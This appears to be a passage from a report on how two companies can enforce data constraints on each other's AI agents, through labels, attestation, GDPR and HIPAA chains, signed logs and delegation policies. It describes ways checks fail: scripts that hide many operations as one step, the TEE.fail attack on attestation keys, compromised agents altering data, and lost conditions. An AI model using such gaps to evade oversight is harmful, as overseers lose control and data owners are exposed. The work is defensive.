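Many instructions, such as "be careful with this data", are too vague to turn into an exact test that software can run. Li and colleagues reply that only rules that decide whether a critical action may proceed need a formal version, and that people can continue to judge the rest. This works for some of A's constraints. Software can easily check a folder or an approval, but it can enforce a rule against disclosing non-public security controls only if someone has marked the passages that describe them.

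Labels can also spread until almost nobody may read the result. If B's benchmark combined data from 20 clients, and each client allowed only itself and B to read its data, only B could read the benchmark. The problem is worse inside a language model, where any part of the text may influence the answer. After B's agent reads one plant 7 file, the software has to apply A's label to everything the agent writes in that session to be safe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls it an open challenge to decide which parts of a model's text to label separately.

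Hiding data from the planner slows this spread, and owners can approve particular releases. Restricting answers to yes or no also helps, but 20 such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so software would have to limit their number. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also suggests labels that record an estimate of how much information an output contains about its source. These would permit more sharing, but enforcement would depend on that estimate instead of a firm rule.

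Checking software may also assess an action's effects incorrectly. If B's agent saves its draft in a shared folder, the software might treat this as an ordinary internal save, even though the supplier can open the folder. Li and colleagues recommend isolating an action with uncertain effects or asking a person, which is safer but creates more approvals. Code is even harder to check, because an agent can write a script that performs many operations but that the software registers as a single step. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running such scripts in a restricted environment that exposes each operation for checking.

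None of these replies helps if B ignores A's labels. Encryption can keep the data unreadable until B's software requests the key, but A then needs a reason to trust that software.

### What can trusted hardware prove?

Some processors can run software in a protected area that the rest of the computer, including its operating system, cannot normally read or change. Through remote attestation, the processor can give another company evidence of which software is running there. For the audit, the exchange could work like this:

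1. A sends B's machine a new random number, which prevents B from reusing an old reply.
2. The processor computes a hash of the software it loaded into the protected area, then signs the hash and the number with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
3. A checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program it has approved.
4. If they match, A sends the key to the plant 7 records in a form that only this protected area can use.

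The approved program could contain B's agent, the label-checking software, and an outgoing mail gate. The records would be readable only inside the protected area, and the program would release the draft only to permitted readers. Constraint State Governance assumes that every transfer goes through the checks, and this arrangement would give A good evidence that it does.

The hash identifies the program but does not show that it works correctly. Someone still has to inspect the code, and B may not want A to read its audit software. An independent reviewer could inspect it and give A the approved hash, but would have to repeat the review whenever the code changed. Attestation can also confirm which language model B is using, but not how the model will interpret an ambiguous rule. If B's agent sends its text to a model on another company's servers, that company's machines need attestation too.

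Attestation also cannot control what people do with the results. B's auditors have to read the draft, and once it is on their screens they can copy it by hand.

Finally, B has physical control of the machine. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. In some cases they extracted the secret keys used for attestation, which would let an attacker fake the evidence that A relies on. Attestation therefore protects much better against a careless agent at an honest company than against a company determined to violate its agreement.

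## What must the two organisations agree on?

When software cannot enforce a constraint on B, A needs a binding promise from B and a way to check whether B has kept it. In some fields the law already requires such promises, and requires B to get the same ones from its subcontractors.

### Laws that pass duties down a chain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers information about identifiable people. A controller decides why and how to process the data, and a processor works on the controller's behalf. If A's maintenance logs name technicians, A is a controller. B is a processor if it handles the logs only on A's behalf.

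Under Article 28, a processor may bring in another processor only with the controller's prior written authorisation. The controller can approve a particular firm or give a general authorisation. Under a general authorisation, the processor must tell the controller about each planned addition or replacement so that the controller can object.

Article 28(4) then requires the first processor to bind the new one by contract to "the same data protection obligations" that it owes the controller. These include following the controller's documented instructions, allowing audits, and deleting or returning the data at the end. If the new processor fails to meet these obligations, the first remains "fully liable" to the controller. If B decides for itself to use the technicians' data in a sales pitch, Article 28(10) treats B as the controller of that use, with a controller's full responsibilities.

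The US health privacy law HIPAA has a similar rule. A company that handles patients' records for a hospital, such as a billing firm, is a "business associate". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR § 164.504* (2018), its contract must require it to ensure that any subcontractor with access to the records agrees to "the same restrictions and conditions". The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains in its sample contract terms that such a subcontractor is also a business associate, so it is directly liable for forbidden disclosures, with civil and sometimes criminal penalties. HHS's list of required contract terms does not include the hospital's approval of each subcontractor, so HIPAA is looser than the GDPR on this point.

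Neither law protects what A most wants to keep secret, because a description of plant 7's security controls is neither personal data nor a health record. A therefore has to write equivalent duties into its contract with B. Both laws also bind organisations but do not control the text their agents exchange. Even if B signed every required clause with a subcontractor, B's agent could still send the subcontractor's agent a brief that omits A's conditions. The law would determine who is responsible for a resulting leak but would not prevent it.

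### Can an agent choose a new partner by itself?

Suppose B's agent gets stuck halfway through the audit. Within a second, it finds a log-analysis agent through the public agent card of another firm, C, and sends that agent a log that names A's technicians.

If A approves processors one by one, the transfer is lawful only if A has already approved C. If A has given a general authorisation, B must tell A about C beforehand. Software can send that notice instantly, but A has no real opportunity to object if the data follows a second later. Article 28 sets no minimum notice period, so A and B should agree on one.

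B also needs a contract with C. Article 28 accepts contracts in electronic form, so this doesn't have to take long, but the terms have to bind C and match what B owes A. Sending a task to the address on C's agent card doesn't by itself create those terms. Whether two agents could agree on them without a person depends on the applicable contract law and the authority each company gave its agent.

Finally, A has to know who C is. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in an opinion that controllers should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor "readily available at all times". This applies however low the risk, and the processor should supply the details without being asked. B would have to verify the provider's name on C's agent card, not just copy it.

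B's agent can choose a firm automatically and still meet these requirements if it chooses from a list of firms that A has approved and that have already signed B's terms. Ordinary software would refuse any firm not on the list. B's agent could then no longer find new partners during a task, which is one of the main attractions of public agent cards. Under HIPAA, B would not have to ask the hospital about C, but C would still have to accept the conditions before receiving any records.

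### Two logs and one missing rule

HHS's sample contract requires a business associate to report any forbidden disclosure "of which it becomes aware", but B may never become aware of one. If its agent lost the condition about A's security review, the email to the supplier would look like routine audit work. A might learn of the leak months later and have no way to tell whose agent lost the condition.

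Ko and colleagues describe this problem in their challenge C5, cross-domain provenance obscurity. Each organisation has its own logs, auditing tools and rules on how long to keep data. A language model also mixes its inputs, so a fact from one company loses its source tag once a model has processed it. In their example, a compromised agent at one company slightly alters a revenue forecast, and a trading agent at another makes a large trade based on it. Neither company's auditors can trace the bad trade back to the altered forecast.

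They suggest three measurements:

- the share of events that auditors can trace from source to final effect
- the share of messages between organisations that carry a valid signature
- the share of critical actions whose chain of causes auditors can reconstruct

The second measurement could come out perfect in the paper's own example even when the forecast is false, because a compromised agent can sign it with its genuine key. The other two measurements rely on a script that searches a database for the full chain, and separate companies don't share such a database.

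Ko and colleagues propose a remedy that hides signatures in the text itself. Each agent would slightly favour certain words, so that a decoder could later identify which agent wrote which passage. They have not tested this, and they acknowledge that a signature must survive rephrasing by later agents. The method would help even less with a lost constraint, because an omitted rule leaves no words to carry a signature.

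Signed records of each handoff would suit A and B better. The scheme could work as follows:

1. A's software signs the message that starts the audit and keeps a copy.
2. B's software returns a signed receipt containing a hash of that message.
3. Whenever one of B's agents passes on the work or sends something out, B's software logs a record that includes the hash of the previous record.
4. B sends A the latest hash every evening, but keeps the records themselves.

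After a leak, B would show A the records that concern the email to the supplier and only the hashes of the rest. A could check that these records and hashes were consistent with the hashes it already held, so it would detect any record B had since rewritten. B would add a random number to each record before hashing it, because otherwise A could guess the contents of a short record and check the guess against the hash.

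If A's signed message contains the condition and B's first internal handoff does not, the condition was lost inside B. If the condition is missing from A's message, A's own agent dropped it. Comparing these two messages would be enough to settle the most likely dispute between the two companies, and B's records about its other clients would stay private.

The records would not show why a model ignored a condition it had received. They would also omit anything B's software failed to log, such as an email from an auditor's private account. They would do little about compositional leakage, because the outsider's questions would still be in two separate logs. The contract therefore has to specify which events B logs, how long it keeps the records and when it must open them. If B deletes its records after 30 days, hashes from the spring will be useless to A in the autumn.

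### Liability along the chain

A usually has no contract with B's subcontractor, C, and cannot inspect its work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes that B monitor C and send A a signed report on C's performance. A then has to judge only whether B is good at checking C, perhaps by relying on an independent body's certification of B's methods. The report could still be false, because the signature proves only that B made it.

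Liability would follow the contracts in the same way. If C's mistake harms A, A claims against B, and B claims against C. Article 28(4) works similarly for personal data. In a long chain, however, the agent that acts may be many steps removed from the person who gave the original instruction. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for renewed authority. The agent cannot pay damages, so in practice its owner accepts the liability. If C wanted to hire a fourth firm, B would have to accept liability for that firm's work or get A's consent.

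Their framework also bases escalation on whether an action can be undone. If a reversible step fails, the software may reassign it automatically. If an irreversible, critical step fails, the software should end the task or bring in a person. They class drafting an email as reversible and sending one to an outsider as irreversible. A's fourth constraint makes the same distinction.

To enforce the terms, Tomašev and colleagues propose that B deposit money before starting. B would get it back unless A challenged the work within a set period, and a panel would decide disputes. This suits work that A can inspect on delivery, but it protects secrets poorly, because a leak may be discovered after the period has ended and compensation cannot make plant 7's weak point secret again. The framework's only remedy for errors discovered late is a lower reputation score for B, so A should negotiate a longer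 period for claims about disclosure.

### Authority, stop conditions and escalation

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) sets out a more detailed document, the Agentic Delegation Policy. The policy sorts an agent's possible actions into three tiers: those it may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. It also specifies when the agent must stop, when it must ask a person, what it may remember, and what its owner must retest after a change.

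One example is a system of agents that prepares hospital patients for discharge. The agents may read a patient's chart on their own and draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, but they may never sign a discharge order. They must stop if missing chart data remains unresolved for two hours. If two agents disagree about a patient's medication, a clinician decides.

A policy for B's audit agent might look like this:

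| Term | Example for the audit |
|---|---|
| May do alone | Read plant 7 files and compare them with the audit standard |
| May only propose | Questions to the supplier; hiring a firm from the approved list |
| May never do | Send audit material outside A and B |
| Stop conditions | A withdraws access; a required file is still missing after two requests |
| Escalation | First to B's audit manager, then to A's security team |
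| Memory | Delete all plant 7 material when the audit ends |
| Changes | Tell A before switching models, and rerun the tests of every limit |

The last row covers the risk that B might switch to a cheaper model in mid-audit.

Under this policy, the agent never sends the report, even after A has approved it. Arora and colleagues recommend that a team first record why a job needs an agent, and they rule out agents where a fixed workflow already does the job or the action is irreversible. Sending an approved report is a single predictable step, so B's ordinary mail software can do this once A's approval arrives, and the agent needs no permission to send anything.

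Arora and colleagues call their document a policy rather than a contract because a specification cannot by itself enforce obligations between two parties. They leave accountability to the organisation. A and B could attach the policy to a contract that settles who is liable and who may inspect records. They would also have to define the policy's terms, including whose security review counts.

Neither proposal has been tested as a whole. *Intelligent AI Delegation* presents a framework without experiments. Two experienced practitioners helped to shape the Agentic Delegation Policy, and its authors name trials on real systems as their next step. Some parts, such as Prakash's tokens and Xu and colleagues' checks on tool calls, have better support from tests, but in each test one team controlled all the software. Nobody has yet shown that liability firebreaks or deposits make one company's agents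 follow another's rules.

### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working out what to recommend. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The project would cover delegation, logging and the tracking of data flows. NIST puts many of the hard points to the public as questions, including how to make logs tamper-proof and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources.

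NIST's proposed project would focus on agents inside an enterprise, where the owner has more control, and its first phase would exclude external agents from untrusted sources. A and B know each other, so this exclusion does not quite cover their case, but a guide written for one company's agents would not tell them how to divide responsibility.

The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for Galluzzo's talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In a blog post that draws on the responses, NIST says many of the identity problems with agents are decades old and urges companies to build on existing standards rather than revert to outdated practices. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in late October. In November, the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*,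 still listed the project as soliciting comments, with no decision on whether to build a demonstration.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The risks include insecure communication between agents and the abuse of identities and privileges. A can use the list to question B before signing, but the list does not bind B.

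### How many companies can audit their agents?

A right to inspect B's records is of little use if B cannot reconstruct what its own agents did. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. If 49% of companies could audit every action, both companies could do so in only about a quarter of randomly chosen pairs (0.49 × 0.49 ≈ 0.24).

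These are respondents' own estimates, and some may be too generous. The sponsor was probably Illumio, a security company whose vice-president of industry strategy, Raghu Nandakumara, comments on the results in the article. Illumio sells software that limits which systems can connect to one another, so it benefits if companies worry about what their agents can reach.

The survey also suggests that few companies have written down the limits that a partner would need to see. When respondents named their two main controls for AI, only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, fewer than chose any other control. There is also little public information about the agents. Arora and colleagues cite an index of 30 deployed agents, of which 25 had no disclosed internal safety evaluations and 23 had no third-party testing.

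Nandakumara argues that a company remains accountable for the agents it deploys, and that the business leader who approved an agent's use should be responsible for the outcome. He reports that financial regulators in the UK and Australia already expect companies to name such a person. A and B could each name this person in their contract, so that A's security team knows whom to call on the third day of the audit.

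### Dividing responsibility for the four constraints

No general rule like Article 28(4) automatically assigns responsibility for A's confidential data. The last column below shows one way A and B could divide it in their contract, with each company answering for its own agents and B also answering for its subcontractors.

| Constraint | Where software or people enforce it | Evidence A receives | Who answers if it fails |
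|---|---|---|---|
| Read only the plant 7 folder | A's file server, through narrow credentials for both companies' agents | A's own access log | A, if it issued too broad a credential or its agent sent other files; B, if its staff or agents misused a credential |
| Use the data only for this audit | B's audit workspace and staff rules | B's access records, a signed statement that B has deleted its copies, and the right to inspect | B |
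| Disclose no non-public security controls | A's filter before sending; B's checks on anything it releases | A's record of what it sent; B's signed record of each release | A, if it sent details that B did not need and had no way to recognise as secret; otherwise B |
| Send nothing outside A and B before A's security review | B's mail server, which waits for A's signed approval | B's receipt for the condition and its linked records of outgoing messages | A, if its handoff left out the condition; otherwise B, including for its subcontractors |
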